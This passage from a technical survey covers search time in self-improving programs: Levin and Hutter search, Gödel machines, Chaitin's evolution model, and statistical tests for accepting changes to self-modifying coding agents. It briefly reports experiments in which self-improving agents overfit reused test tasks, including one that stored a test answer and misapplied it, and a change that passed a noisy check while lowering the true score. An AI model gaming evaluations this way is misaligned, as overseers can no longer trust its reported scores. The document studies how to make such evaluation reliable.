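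A small change in μ turns very slow growth into exponential growth, even though the rule for making proposals stays the same. This gain is larger than any achieved above by changing the mutation rate, but it depends on much stronger assumptions. The score has no upper limit, and μ and σ are the same at every level, so a high-scoring program is as easy to improve in relative terms as a low-scoring one. On a benchmark with a maximum score, μ must eventually fall below 1. Whether μ is above 1 at any level for a particular language model has to be measured.

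Language models may also produce some kinds of program more often than others, regardless of score. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the possibility that when a model rewrites programs repeatedly, they drift towards forms common in its training data. Such a bias would shorten the search if the target program has a common form and lengthen it if the form is unusual, much as a low mutation rate suits OneMax but not a problem where the search must cross a wide gap.

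Some systems already adjust their language model's proposals during the search. *AdaEvolve* (2026) raises the chance of trying something different, from 10% towards 70%, as recent gains shrink, and asks a model for a new overall approach when progress stalls everywhere. It outperformed open-source systems with fixed schedules across 185 problems. In packing 26 circles into a square, it scored 2.636, compared with 2.635 for Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. These comparisons cover final scores, with no theorem on running time, so we can't tell from them whether the adjustments speed up the search by a constant factor or change how the search time grows with the size of the problem.

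## What changes when there is no limit to the programs that can be tried?

The search times so far depend on a size that stays fixed during the search, either the number of programs or the length of a string. An open-ended search space has no such size. Even the logarithmic growth in Wang's simulations gives no finite search time for an infinite set, because log n grows without limit as n does. A system also cannot propose infinitely many programs with equal probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1. They would add up to zero if each were zero, and to infinity if each were any larger.

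Some programs must therefore be more likely to be proposed than others. If a system proposes program p with probability P(p) each time, independently of earlier proposals, it needs 1/P(p) proposals on average to find p, however many other programs exist. With n equally likely programs, this average is n, which is the earlier result for blind search.

A common choice is to give a program of l bits the probability 2⁻ˡ, as if coin tosses had produced it. The code must then be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, so that the probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1. Finding a particular 20-bit program takes about a million proposals on average, and each extra bit doubles that number. Program length thus replaces the log₂ n used for a finite set.

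A long program can be easy to find under other proposal distributions. Suppose a useful change to a coding agent is 500 tokens (short pieces of text) long, and a language model gives each correct token a probability of 99%. The model will write the change correctly about once in 150 attempts, which is roughly how often coin tosses would produce a given 7-bit program. At 90% per token, it would need about 8 × 10²² attempts, roughly as many as coin tosses would need to produce a given 76-bit program.

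If a system can try any program, some of the candidates will never stop, and no general procedure can identify all of them. A system that waited for each candidate to finish would eventually get stuck. The search must therefore ration running time among candidates, and its length is better measured in computing steps than in the number of programs proposed.

### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin found a way to search all programs without getting stuck. It works for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, sets it out in rounds:

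1. Start with a budget of T = 1 step.
2. Allow each program p a share of P(p) × T steps to run and have its output checked. Skip programs whose share is less than one step.
3. If no output solves the problem, double T and repeat.

A round takes at most about T steps, because the shares add up to no more than T. If p needs t steps to run and check, the search finds it once T exceeds t/P(p), which is 2ˡ × t for a program of l bits. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives this bound for a version that runs all programs in parallel, each at a speed proportional to 2⁻ˡ. Working in rounds takes at most four times as long, since the last budget may be up to twice what was needed and the earlier rounds together take no longer than the last.

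Suppose the program we need is 20 bits long and takes 1,000 steps to run and check. Its share first exceeds 1,000 steps when T is 2³⁰, and the rounds up to and including that one take at most 2³¹ steps in total. The table gives the same calculation for other lengths, assuming a billion steps per second.

| Length in bits | Steps at most | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1 billion | 2 seconds |
| 21 | 4.3 billion | 4 seconds |
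| 30 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 37 minutes |
| 40 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 26 days |
| 50 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 73 years |
| 100 | 2.6 × 10³³ | 8 × 10¹⁶ years |

Each extra bit in a program's length doubles the time needed to find it. The program's running time matters much less, because the bound on search time grows only in proportion to it. A 20-bit program that runs for a million steps takes about as long to find as a 30-bit program that runs for a thousand.

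Levin's search is optimal in how its running time grows with the size of the problem. If the best program p needs f(k) steps on a problem of size k, the search needs at most a constant times f(k). The constant is about 1/P(p), which doesn't depend on k, but for a 100-bit program it is about 10³⁰. Schmidhuber remarks that constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense in this universe, and a program of only about 63 characters, less than a line of code, is enough to reach that limit.

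One of Hutter's examples shows that a constant factor can hide a large slowdown. A simple variant of the search gives the first program on a list every second step, the next program every second remaining step, and so on, so program k gets one step in 2ᵏ. Li and Vitányi, who proposed this variant, suggested that it scales worse with k than a variant with a better schedule. But the better variant is itself a program on the list, so the simple variant runs it too and is slower by only a constant factor, which is 2 raised to the better variant's position.

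Schmidhuber uses a stricter standard. A search is n-bias-optimal if, in any total time T, it solves every problem that has a solution p whose creation and testing take at most P(p) × T/n steps. Every program therefore gets at least 1/n of the time that its probability warrants. *The New AI* notes that this standard, unlike Levin's, does not ignore huge constants. The standard still takes the proposal distribution as given, so a perfectly bias-optimal search can take 10³⁰ steps if the distribution gives the right program a tiny probability.

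### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin's search is of little use when checking an answer takes about as long as finding it, as in multiplying two large matrices. Hutter's algorithm checks programs instead, by looking for proofs that they are correct. It starts from a known program for the problem, or a formal specification of it, and runs three processes at once:

- One process, with 10% of the computing, goes through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some program p always gives the same output as the known one and never exceeds a time bound tₚ.
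- Another, also with 10%, calculates these time bounds for the input in question.
- The remaining 80% runs the program with the lowest bound so far, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and switches whenever a program with a lower bound turns up.

This resembles a self-improving system whose score is a proven time bound, but it isn't recursive because the process that searches for better programs never changes.

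Hutter proves that for every program p with such a proof, and every input x,

total time ≤ 5 × tₚ(x) + dₚ × (time to calculate tₚ(x)) + cₚ

The factor of 5 comes from the third process, where restarting with doubled allowances can take up to four times as long as the time bound. This process gets 80% of the computing, and 4 divided by 0.8 is 5. Hutter could lower the factor to just above 4, and Schmidhuber reports that Hutter later said it can come arbitrarily close to 1.

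The constants include the time taken by the exponential search. The constant dₚ is 40 × 2 raised to the combined length of the program and its time bound. The constant cₚ is 40 × 2ᴸ⁺¹ × a term of order L², where L is the length of the proof in bits, because there are fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ proofs of up to L bits and checking each takes order L² steps. If that term is exactly L², a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, gives a cₚ of about 10³⁰⁹ steps.

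Unlike in Levin's search, cₚ is added to the running time rather than multiplying it. The standard method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and a faster one takes on the order of n²·⁸¹. Nobody knew whether a method of order n² log n existed. If one does, with a proof and an easily calculated bound, Hutter's algorithm takes at most five times as long, plus a constant, even though nobody has found the method. But the constant becomes negligible only for matrices so large that multiplying them takes far more than 10³⁰⁹ steps.

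"Fastest" here means that, on sufficiently large inputs, the program is within a factor of 5 of any program with a proof of correctness and a provable time bound that can be calculated quickly. The restriction to provable programs is necessary because, by Blum's speed-up theorem, some problems have no fastest program, only an endless sequence of faster and longer ones. Hutter describes his result as a further warning about notation that hides constants, in which even 10⁴² counts as a constant of order 1.

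Hutter's algorithm consists of the problem's specification plus a fixed amount of code, so a program not much longer than the shortest specification has a running time within a factor of 5 of the fastest program's. Searching among ever longer programs can therefore save only a limited number of steps and cannot improve the growth rate of the running time.

### Reusing earlier solutions

Levin's and Hutter's methods start afresh on every problem. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver works through a sequence of tasks and stores each program that solves one. Later programs can call a stored program or edit a copy of it, but they can't change the original. On the next task, half the search time goes to programs that extend the latest successful program. The other half goes to programs with a new beginning, which can still use the stored ones. Within each half, time is divided among programs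 as in Levin's search.

Reusing an old solution can make the search far faster because it shortens the new code that must be found. Suppose the next task needs a 50-bit program from scratch but only 10 more bits if added to the previous solution, and testing either program takes 1,000 steps. Schmidhuber shows that the method is 8-bias-optimal, which limits the search to 8 × 2¹⁰ × 1,000 steps, or about 8 million. Levin's search for the 50-bit program could take 2.3 × 10¹⁸ steps. If the old solution doesn't help, trying to extend it about doubles the search time.

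Schmidhuber tested the method on 60 tasks. The first 30 were to write a row of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, with up to 30 of each. The search solved these in about 0.3 days on a personal computer. The other 30 were versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Within a few more days, the system found a program that solved the puzzle for any number of disks, including 30, where the shortest solution has more than a billion moves. The system reused earlier code in the opening of a program. That opening changed the probabilities of the code that followed, which made the search about 1,000 times faster.

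A thousandfold gain is equivalent to shortening the program by about ten bits. The gain depended on the order of the tasks, which Schmidhuber chose so that the system would learn something about recursion first. The search is guaranteed to exploit a useful earlier solution if there is one, but there may not be.

### The Gödel machine

The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver can adjust its proposals but not its basic way of dividing up time. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a machine that can rewrite all its software. It starts with one program for its task and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever is known about its environment, and its utility, the quantity it should maximise, such as the expected total reward over its lifetime. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

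utility of making this rewrite now > utility of continuing unchanged

When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher as well.

A system that continues unchanged keeps searching, so the utility of continuing already includes the benefit of any better rewrite that the present searcher would find later. The proof therefore shows that rewriting now is better than waiting, which is all Schmidhuber means by calling the rewrite "globally optimal". A mediocre rewrite qualifies if the present searcher would take too long to find a better one. The result also assumes that the axioms are consistent.

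Some benefits are easy to prove. To show that doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher is worthwhile, the machine needs to prove only that making the change takes a negligible part of its lifetime. It does not need to calculate its utility with or without the change. The machine cannot prove the benefits of some other improvements, because its axioms are too weak or the proof would need more time or memory than it has, so it must ignore them, however large they are.

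The initial proof searcher applies Levin's method to proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. Suppose the right technique consists of ten instructions, each chosen from 64 possibilities, and runs for 1,000 steps. Its probability is 64⁻¹⁰, or 2⁻⁶⁰, so the search takes on the order of 1,000 × 2⁶⁰ steps, or about 10²¹. At a billion steps per second, that would take over 36,000 years.

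Schmidhuber argues that the Gödel machine can escape such constants, which he puts at far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for Levin's and Hutter's methods, because it can rewrite the proof searcher that causes them. This is true in principle, but the original searcher has to find the first useful rewrite at its original speed. The optimality theorem applies only once the machine has found a rewrite, so it doesn't limit how long the search takes.

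MacFie (2016), in *Analysis of Algorithms and Partial Algorithms*, proves a similar result for theorem provers that look for better theorem provers. A prover's score is the average of e^(−λ × steps) over random problems, with zero for any proof it never finds. Here λ sets how fast an answer loses value with time. If some prover is provably correct and provably scores above s, the scores of the successive provers tend to at least s. MacFie gives no rate, and a successor can score lower than its predecessor. For example, a prover proven to score above 0.3 may score 0.6, while its successor, proven to score above 0.4, scores 0.45.

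### Chaitin's evolving software

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin's model of evolution gives a rate of improvement because it ignores the computation needed to test programs. Its organisms are programs whose fitness depends on how close they come to something that no program can compute. *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) describes two such targets. One is the Busy Beaver function, roughly the largest number that a program of a given length can output before it stops. The other is the halting probability Ω, the chance that a self-delimiting program made by coin tosses eventually stops. Ω is the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all such programs that stop, where l is the program's length. Anyone who knew the first N bits of Ω could work out which programs of up to N bits stop.

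A mutation in this model is a random program that takes the current organism as input and outputs a new one, so it can change the whole organism at once. Short mutations are the most likely. According to *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021), Chaitin showed that this evolution reaches N bits of this kind of information within on the order of N²(log N)² mutations. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) gives almost the same rate for Ω, and notes that mutations drawn uniformly would take exponential time.

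A simplified version shows where the rate comes from. The organism is a number below Ω, starting at 0. Mutation k tries to add 2⁻ᵏ, and the test accepts the result if it is still below Ω. Once mutation 1 has been tried, the organism is within 1/2 of Ω, because either the addition succeeded or the gap was already that small. Once mutation 2 has been tried after that, the gap is at most 1/4. After mutations 1 to N have been tried in that order, even with other mutations in between, the gap is at most 2⁻ᴺ.

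Specifying k takes slightly more than log₂ k bits, so mutation k comes up about once in k × (log k)² proposals. The waits for k from 1 to N add up to order N²(log N)². Ignoring constants, this total is between N² and N³ when N is above 16.

| How the mutations arise | Steps | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | about 2ᴺ | about 1 million | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Cumulative random change | between N² and N³ | 400 to 8,000 | 10,000 to 1 million |
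| Directed choice | about N | 20 | 100 |

In directed choice, someone who already knows Ω picks the right mutation each time, so the search needs at most one step per bit. Cumulative random change is much faster than exhaustive search because the test gives partial credit, as LeadingOnes does.

The difficulty is that no program can decide in general whether a number is below Ω. If it is, we can confirm this by running more and more programs until enough of them have stopped, but if it isn't, the test may run forever. The model therefore relies on an oracle, an imaginary device that answers such questions in a single step. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) points out that the Busy Beaver version likewise requires a solution to the halting problem. No computable function of N can bound the search time measured in ordinary computing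 steps, because such a bound would make Ω computable.

MacFie's procedure resembles directed choice without an oracle. It builds the next prover one bit at a time, using the current prover to check whether some program that starts with the bits chosen so far meets the threshold. A program of N bits takes about N rounds of checks, but each check starts a proof search that may never end.

### What self-modification cannot add

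A self-improving system cannot create Chaitin's oracle by rewriting itself. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, takes a fixed source of outside answers, A, and considers all yes-or-no tasks that some program with access to A can solve for every input. A system with access to A can't solve any task outside this set by rewriting itself, even if it also rewrites its tests and the procedure that produces its rewrites. This is because a single fixed program with access to A can simulate the original system, carry out each rewrite as it occurs and run the result, so it can solve every task that the self-improving system solves. No program with access to A can decide which programs with access to A will stop, so a self-improving system with the same access can't either.

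Fixed training data does not change this, because the simulating program could have contained the data from the start. A new source of answers can enlarge the set of solvable tasks, but only if it supplies something that programs with access to A could not compute. An agent with such a source could solve new tasks even if its code stayed the same.

The theorem does not limit speed. In one of Lu's examples, an agent solves a task slowly but stores each answer in a table. The range of inputs it can answer quickly grows forever, but it never solves a task it couldn't solve before. Most improvements that matter in practice could be of this kind, since the theory treats a program that takes a billion years as equal to one that takes a second.

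Lu also proves a lower bound on the number of yes-or-no questions a learner must ask a teacher to identify one of 2^r possible rules. After q answers there are at most 2^q possible sequences of answers, so the learner needs at least r questions in the worst case, however it rewrites itself between them. An acceptance test that reports only whether a candidate is better also gives one yes-or-no answer per proposal. By the same argument, a deterministic system that learns only from such a test, and has no information about which of 2^r targets is correct, needs at least r tests in the worst case to identify it.

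Self-revision can still improve the order of the questions. In Lu's experiments with rules that took 12 questions to identify, the most common kinds of input changed halfway through. Lu then measured the share of inputs whose answers were already certain. After the change, this share averaged 49.7% over the stages before the last question for a program that kept revising how it chose questions, and 9.4% for one that did not. A greedy rule that chose each question using the current sample of inputs reached 53.2%. It examined sample inputs 768 times per run, compared with 49,920 for the self-revising program.

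### Evolution on an infinite tree

An open-ended process need not have a target. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) asks where such a process leads in the long run. He models a population of programs that design their successors, starting from a single program. The possible designs form an infinite tree, because a system would practically never return to an earlier program. One terabyte can encode any of about 7 × 10^2,408,239,965,311 different programs.

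The probabilities of the designs a program proposes depend only on that program, but humans decide how much computing its descendants receive. Harris calls this amount the program's fitness. A program with fitness 2 contributes twice as much to the next generation as one with fitness 1.

Fitness does not necessarily rise. If each program designs only one successor, the tree is a single line with no alternatives to select from, so fitness can follow any pattern, including a steady fall towards zero. Even when there are alternatives, a program's own fitness is a poor guide to its long-run success. Suppose program X has fitness 10 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program Y has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. X's line grows tenfold in the first generation and then stays the same size. Y's line doubles every generation after the first, so it is larger after five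 generations.

The lineage exponent captures this difference. Let Z(s) be the size that one unit of a program's line would reach after s generations if nothing limited the total population. It equals the product of the line's average fitness in each generation, and the lineage exponent is

limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

A program's exponent is its line's long-run average growth factor per generation, which is 1 for X and 2 for Y. In this model, the exponent defines improvement potential exactly. A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's. Evolution can therefore preserve the first program's potential, by eliminating lines that have less, but it cannot increase it.

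Harris proves that average fitness approaches a maximum, f*, if fitness has an upper limit and the system meets a condition he calls η-locking. Under η-locking, every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and designs only further copies. The maximum f* is the highest fitness attained or approached arbitrarily closely by any program that a line of designs can reach from the first one.

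Under the weaker condition that each program has probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can fluctuate forever, because that successor's own descendants may be worse. If fitness has no upper limit, locking ensures that the average exceeds any given level at some point. But programs with zero fitness can make up a large share of the population, and Harris leaves open whether the average can keep falling back to low levels.

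The proof for bounded fitness uses a level a slightly below f* and compares locked copies with fitness above a to the rest of the population. These locked copies grow by more than a factor of a each generation and stay in their group. The rest of the population grows by at most a factor of a, because every unlocked program with fitness above a passes at least a share η of its offspring to the locked group. The locked copies with fitness above a therefore take over.

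This is a result about the limit, and Harris gives no rate of approach. We can extract a bound from his proof if we know when a sufficiently good program appears. Suppose locked copies with fitness b, above a, first appear in generation k, and c is their size on the scale used for Z. The share of the population outside the high-fitness locked group in generation t is then at most

(a/b)ᵗ × bᵏ/c

This falls exponentially with t, but bᵏ/c can be as large as we like because η-locking doesn't limit how late the good program appears or how rare it is.

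For example, suppose η is 10% and a line of 1,000 programs with fitness 1 leads to a program with fitness 2, all of whose descendants also have fitness 2. Of the offspring of each program on the line, 10% are locked copies and 90% are the next program. Average fitness stays at 1 for the first 1,000 generations, after which the better program makes up only about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ of the population. Its descendants need another 152 generations to make up half the population, or about 10,600 if they are only 1% fitter than the rest. With a line of a million programs, the condition would still hold, but average fitness would not rise for a million generations.

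A finite population might never get there. Harris's model lets a program make up an arbitrarily small share of the population, but in a population of a million, the expected number of programs still on the line would fall below one after about 131 generations.

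## How much time does it take to tell a real improvement from a false one?

Most of the models so far assume that the system knows each candidate's score exactly. But a coding agent's score comes from a limited set of tasks, and the agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the score can be wrong. Such errors can trap a search as well as slow it. In Wang's four-program example, scores in the wrong order trapped a third of the runs. An acceptance test can let through fewer false improvements, but only by running more tasks or rejecting more real improvements.

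*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much an agent's score varies between identical runs. The study combined three models with two scaffolds and ran each agent ten times, at two settings of randomness, on the 500 software problems of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 21.4% of the problems in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. Setting the models to always pick the most likely next word did not remove the variation. A candidate that beats the current program by two or three points in a single run may therefore be no better.

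### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose two programs each attempt n tasks drawn at random and solve about half of them. Each result is 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.25, so the difference between the two programs' scores has a standard error, or typical random error, of √(0.5/n).

To accept a useless candidate only 5% of the time, the test must require an observed gain of 1.645 standard errors. To accept a truly better candidate 80% of the time, a rate called the test's power, the true gain must lie another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold. A true gain of δ must therefore equal 2.487 standard errors, which gives

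n = 2.487² × 0.5 ÷ δ² ≈ 3.09 ÷ δ²

Detecting a 10-point gain (δ = 0.1) takes about 310 tasks per program, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 31,000. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the same kind of approximation.

Halving the size of an improvement quadruples the number of tasks needed to tell it from chance. On a benchmark with a maximum score, later improvements tend to be both smaller and rarer. If an improvement is half as large and half as common as the last one, finding and confirming it takes about eight times as many task attempts, because the system must test twice as many candidates on four times as many tasks each.

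### Using the same tasks for both programs

A program can look better because it happened to get easier tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both programs the same tasks and comparing their results task by task. The number of tasks then depends on how often the two results differ. If they differ on a share d of the tasks, then

n ≈ 6.18 × d ÷ δ²

For unrelated tasks and a 50% success rate, d is 1/2. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of solving a task is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two attempts at a task with a success chance of x differ with probability 2x(1 − x), which averages 1/3 over all tasks. Pairing therefore reduces the number of tasks needed by a third if the same tasks are hard for both programs.

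| True gain | Tasks per program, different tasks | Tasks per program, same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 310 | 210 |
| 5 points | 1,240 | 820 |
| 2 points | 7,700 | 5,200 |
| 1 point | 31,000 | 21,000 |

In general, the number of tasks needed falls by a fraction equal to the correlation between the two programs' results, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller's worked example for that correlation gives a reduction of only a third, which does not follow from his formula.

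Few benchmarks have 21,000 tasks, but the programs can attempt each task many times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing and averaging repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller. In Miller's example, the total number of attempts stays the same, so 500 tasks would need about 41 attempts each to reveal a 1-point gain. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues similarly calls for about 36 runs of the 500 tasks to detect a 1-point gain, and about 9 to detect a 2-point gain. Repeated attempts show more precisely how the programs compare on those 500 tasks, but a change that helps there may do nothing elsewhere.

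Testing on this scale takes far more computing than writing the candidate. The 60,000 attempts by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens, about 426,000 per attempt. If writing a change to the agent's code takes about as many tokens as one attempt at a benchmark task, testing it on 310 tasks takes 310 times as many. Confirming a 1-point gain on shared tasks would take about 9 billion tokens for the candidate alone. At ten minutes per attempt, the change would take ten minutes to write and 143 days to test one task at a time, or about a day and a half with a hundred running at once.

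### When real improvements are rare

When real improvements are rare, a test with a 5% false-positive rate can accept more useless changes than real improvements. Suppose 1% of proposals are real improvements of 10 points and the rest have no effect. Out of 10,000 proposals, 100 are improvements, and a test with 80% power accepts 80 of them. It also accepts 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. Of the 575 accepted changes, 80 are real improvements, or about 14%.

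The average time to a real, accepted improvement is

time per proposal and test ÷ (share of proposals that are improvements × power)

Here the divisor is 0.01 × 0.8, so the system needs 125 proposals on average. The table compares this test with others, counting only the candidates' own task attempts.

| Acceptance test | Accepted changes that are real | Proposals per real improvement | Task attempts per real improvement |
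|---|---|---|---|
| 310 tasks, accept any higher score | 2% | 101 | 31,000 |
| 310 tasks, 5% false positives | 14% | 125 | 39,000 |
| 310 tasks, 0.09% false positives | 75% | 380 | 118,000 |
| 785 tasks, 0.09% false positives | 90% | 125 | 98,000 |
| Up to three tests on 310 new tasks each, all at 5% | 98% | 195 | 65,000 |

If the number of tasks stays at 310, a stricter threshold reduces the test's power from 80% to 26%, so the search takes three times as many proposals. Retesting adds much less time, because fewer than 6% of candidates pass the first test and need a second or third. A useless candidate has only a one in 8,000 chance of passing all three. This calculation assumes new tasks for each test, because a candidate that was lucky on one set would keep its advantage if the system reused that set. The Darwin Gödel Machine also tests in stages, starting with 10 tasks.

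Changes that have no effect do little harm beyond cluttering the program, but changes that lower the true score can undo earlier progress. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested agents built on small Qwen2.5 models that rewrote their own instructions for solving school mathematics problems. A simple rule accepted any change that raised the score on 40 tasks, which were reused every round. When a large real improvement was available, the rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them showed no gain on 120 fresh tasks. When none was available, it accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, 72% to 100% of them were false, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 points. The second experiment also made the agents' answers more random, so the difference was not due to the rarity of real improvements alone.

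### Stopping a test early

A test with a fixed number of tasks takes as long for an obvious improvement as for a doubtful one. ZayxShawn's alternative works like a series of bets. The system starts with a stake of 1 and considers only tasks where the candidate and the current program get different results. On each one, it bets half its current stake on the candidate, so the stake grows by half if the candidate solved the task and shrinks by half if the current program did. The system accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins.

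If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, or 5%. This limit holds however often the system checks the stake, so the system can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In an ordinary test, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result would raise the error rate.

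In the experiments with a large real improvement, this test accepted only that improvement and used about 18% fewer task attempts than the simple rule. The saving should shrink when improvements are rare, because the published algorithm stops early only when it accepts a candidate. The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so the base-rate problem remains.

The size of the bet matters too. Suppose a real improvement wins 60% of the tasks on which the two programs' results differ. This would happen if the old program succeeded on about 50% of all tasks, the new one succeeded on 60%, and their results were independent. If half the stake is bet each time, the stake tends to shrink and has at most a 49% chance of ever reaching 20. If a fifth is bet instead, the stake tends to grow and typically reaches 20 after about 150 tasks on which the results differ.

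### Limiting errors over a whole run

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, set a limit for the whole run. Their method, TRUST, bounds the expected share of accepted changes that lower the true score by a stated margin or more. In the main experiments the limit was 30% and the margin was 10 points. TRUST also accumulates evidence by betting, but differs from ZayxShawn's test in four ways:

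- A candidate only has to show that it is not worse by the full margin. Equal results therefore count slightly in its favour.
- The 30% error budget covers all rounds. Divided equally over 30 rounds, it requires the first accepted candidate to multiply its stake by 100. After one acceptance the requirement falls to 50, and after two to 33, because the limit applies to a share of all accepted changes.
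- A language model reads each candidate and the history of the run, and can give promising candidates a larger part of the budget. Its mistakes can slow the search but do not break the guarantee.
- The standard of proof rises slightly for tasks that the system has used before, since proposals may have adapted to them.

The guarantee depends on setting this last correction high enough, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right value from data.

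The experiments tested TRUST on HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles), DROP (reading questions that often require arithmetic) and APPS (programming problems), with the models DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. The models stayed fixed while the system changed the agent's reasoning rules, memory, choice of source texts and workflow. Each run had 30 rounds, and each round tested one candidate on up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200. A separate set of 300 tasks measured the true effect of every change. The table gives averages over five runs and compares TRUST with the rule of accepting any higher score. "False" changes are accepted changes that did not raise the score on the separate tasks.

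| Benchmark and model | Final gain in points, any higher score | Final gain in points, TRUST | False changes, any higher score | False changes, TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 7.87 | 11.58 | 65% | 10% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 20.66 | 27.72 | 45% | 0% |
| DROP, DeepSeek | 36.24 | 31.47 | 35% | 0% |
| DROP, Qwen | 15.15 | 17.22 | 37% | 0% |
| APPS, DeepSeek | 33.89 | 34.55 | 41% | 0% |
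| APPS, Qwen | 28.03 | 26.53 | 50% | 7% |
| Average | 23.64 | 24.84 | 45.59% | 2.78% |

TRUST nearly eliminated false changes, but its average final gain was only 1.2 points higher than the simple rule's, and the simple rule finished ahead in two of the six settings. ZayxShawn's test gained 22.40 points on average. TRUST also rejected about 86% of the real improvements, while the simple rule rejected about half. These rejections did little harm because Gao and colleagues had planted serious weaknesses in the starting agent, so a few large repairs brought most of the gain. For example, one planted instruction was to answer every question with the first title in the source texts. A mature system whose remaining improvements are small would have fewer such repairs to find.

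The simple rule went wrong in one programming run, where a proposed change told the agent to finish once its program would pass the first example in the problem. On the 40 test tasks, four results improved, two got worse and 34 stayed the same. The average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the rule accepted the change. On the 300 separate tasks, however, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%.

Reusing tasks makes such mistakes more likely. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues used the same 20 tasks in every round, both to suggest changes and to test them. After ten rounds, the score on those tasks had risen 24.4 points, while the score on 100 separate tasks had fallen 2.2 points. In one case, the agent stored the answer to a test question about a Lady Gaga album. It then retrieved the answer for an unrelated question that also contained the word "album", and dropped the source text it needed.

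### Strictness and speed

Gao and colleagues varied the margin on HotpotQA with DeepSeek.

| Tolerated loss | Final gain in points | Real improvements accepted | False changes among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 points | 4.87 | 2% | 0% |
| 10 points | 11.58 | 18% | 10% |
| 15 points | 11.59 | 66% | 58% |

With no tolerated loss, TRUST accepted nothing in 30 rounds, because its betting rules would require the first accepted candidate to win at least 11 of 40 tasks and lose none. With a 10-point margin, five wins and no losses would be enough. Both figures leave out the correction for reused tasks and assume that the budget is split equally and each task is scored pass or fail.

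A 5-point margin delayed the first rise in the average score until round 21. A 15-point margin brought early gains, but the score later fell by as much as 5.3 points. At that margin, a candidate that matched the current program's results on all 40 tasks would multiply its stake by about 45, enough to pass once TRUST has accepted two changes. The 10-point margin worked best here, but the right value depends on the number of tasks and the size of the available improvements, which a system does not know in advance.

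Stricter limits on false acceptances across a whole run can stop progress altogether. Gao and colleagues also tested two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine, an earlier method that limits the chance of making even one false acceptance. Across all 30 runs, one version accepted nothing and the other accepted three changes. The second version uses Hoeffding's bound, a standard one that holds for any distribution of results. With 40 tasks and the method's settings, that bound requires an observed gain of about 32 points in the first round and 52 in the last. The requirement rises because later tests get smaller shares of the error budget. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system that also gives each new test a smaller share and keeps the current program when the evidence is unclear. Such a system becomes harder to change as a run goes on, when the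 remaining improvements are likely to be small.

### Scoring edits before running them

A system can also save testing time by discarding candidates it predicts will do poorly. Darzi and colleagues found better agents with such predictions than without them, even though the predictions correlated only weakly with the measured results.

Each run began with 96 sample edits to a coding agent. The system tested each edited agent four times on 16 programming tasks, then fitted a linear formula that predicts an edited agent's score from the agent's score before the edit and eight numbers that summarise the text of the edit. In each of 24 steps, the system wrote eight edits and tested only the one with the highest predicted score. The table shows the share of separate tasks that the final agent solved, averaged over twelve runs.

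| Model and benchmark | Starting agent | Prediction from the parent's score only | Huxley-Gödel selection | Full prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 84.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 23.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |

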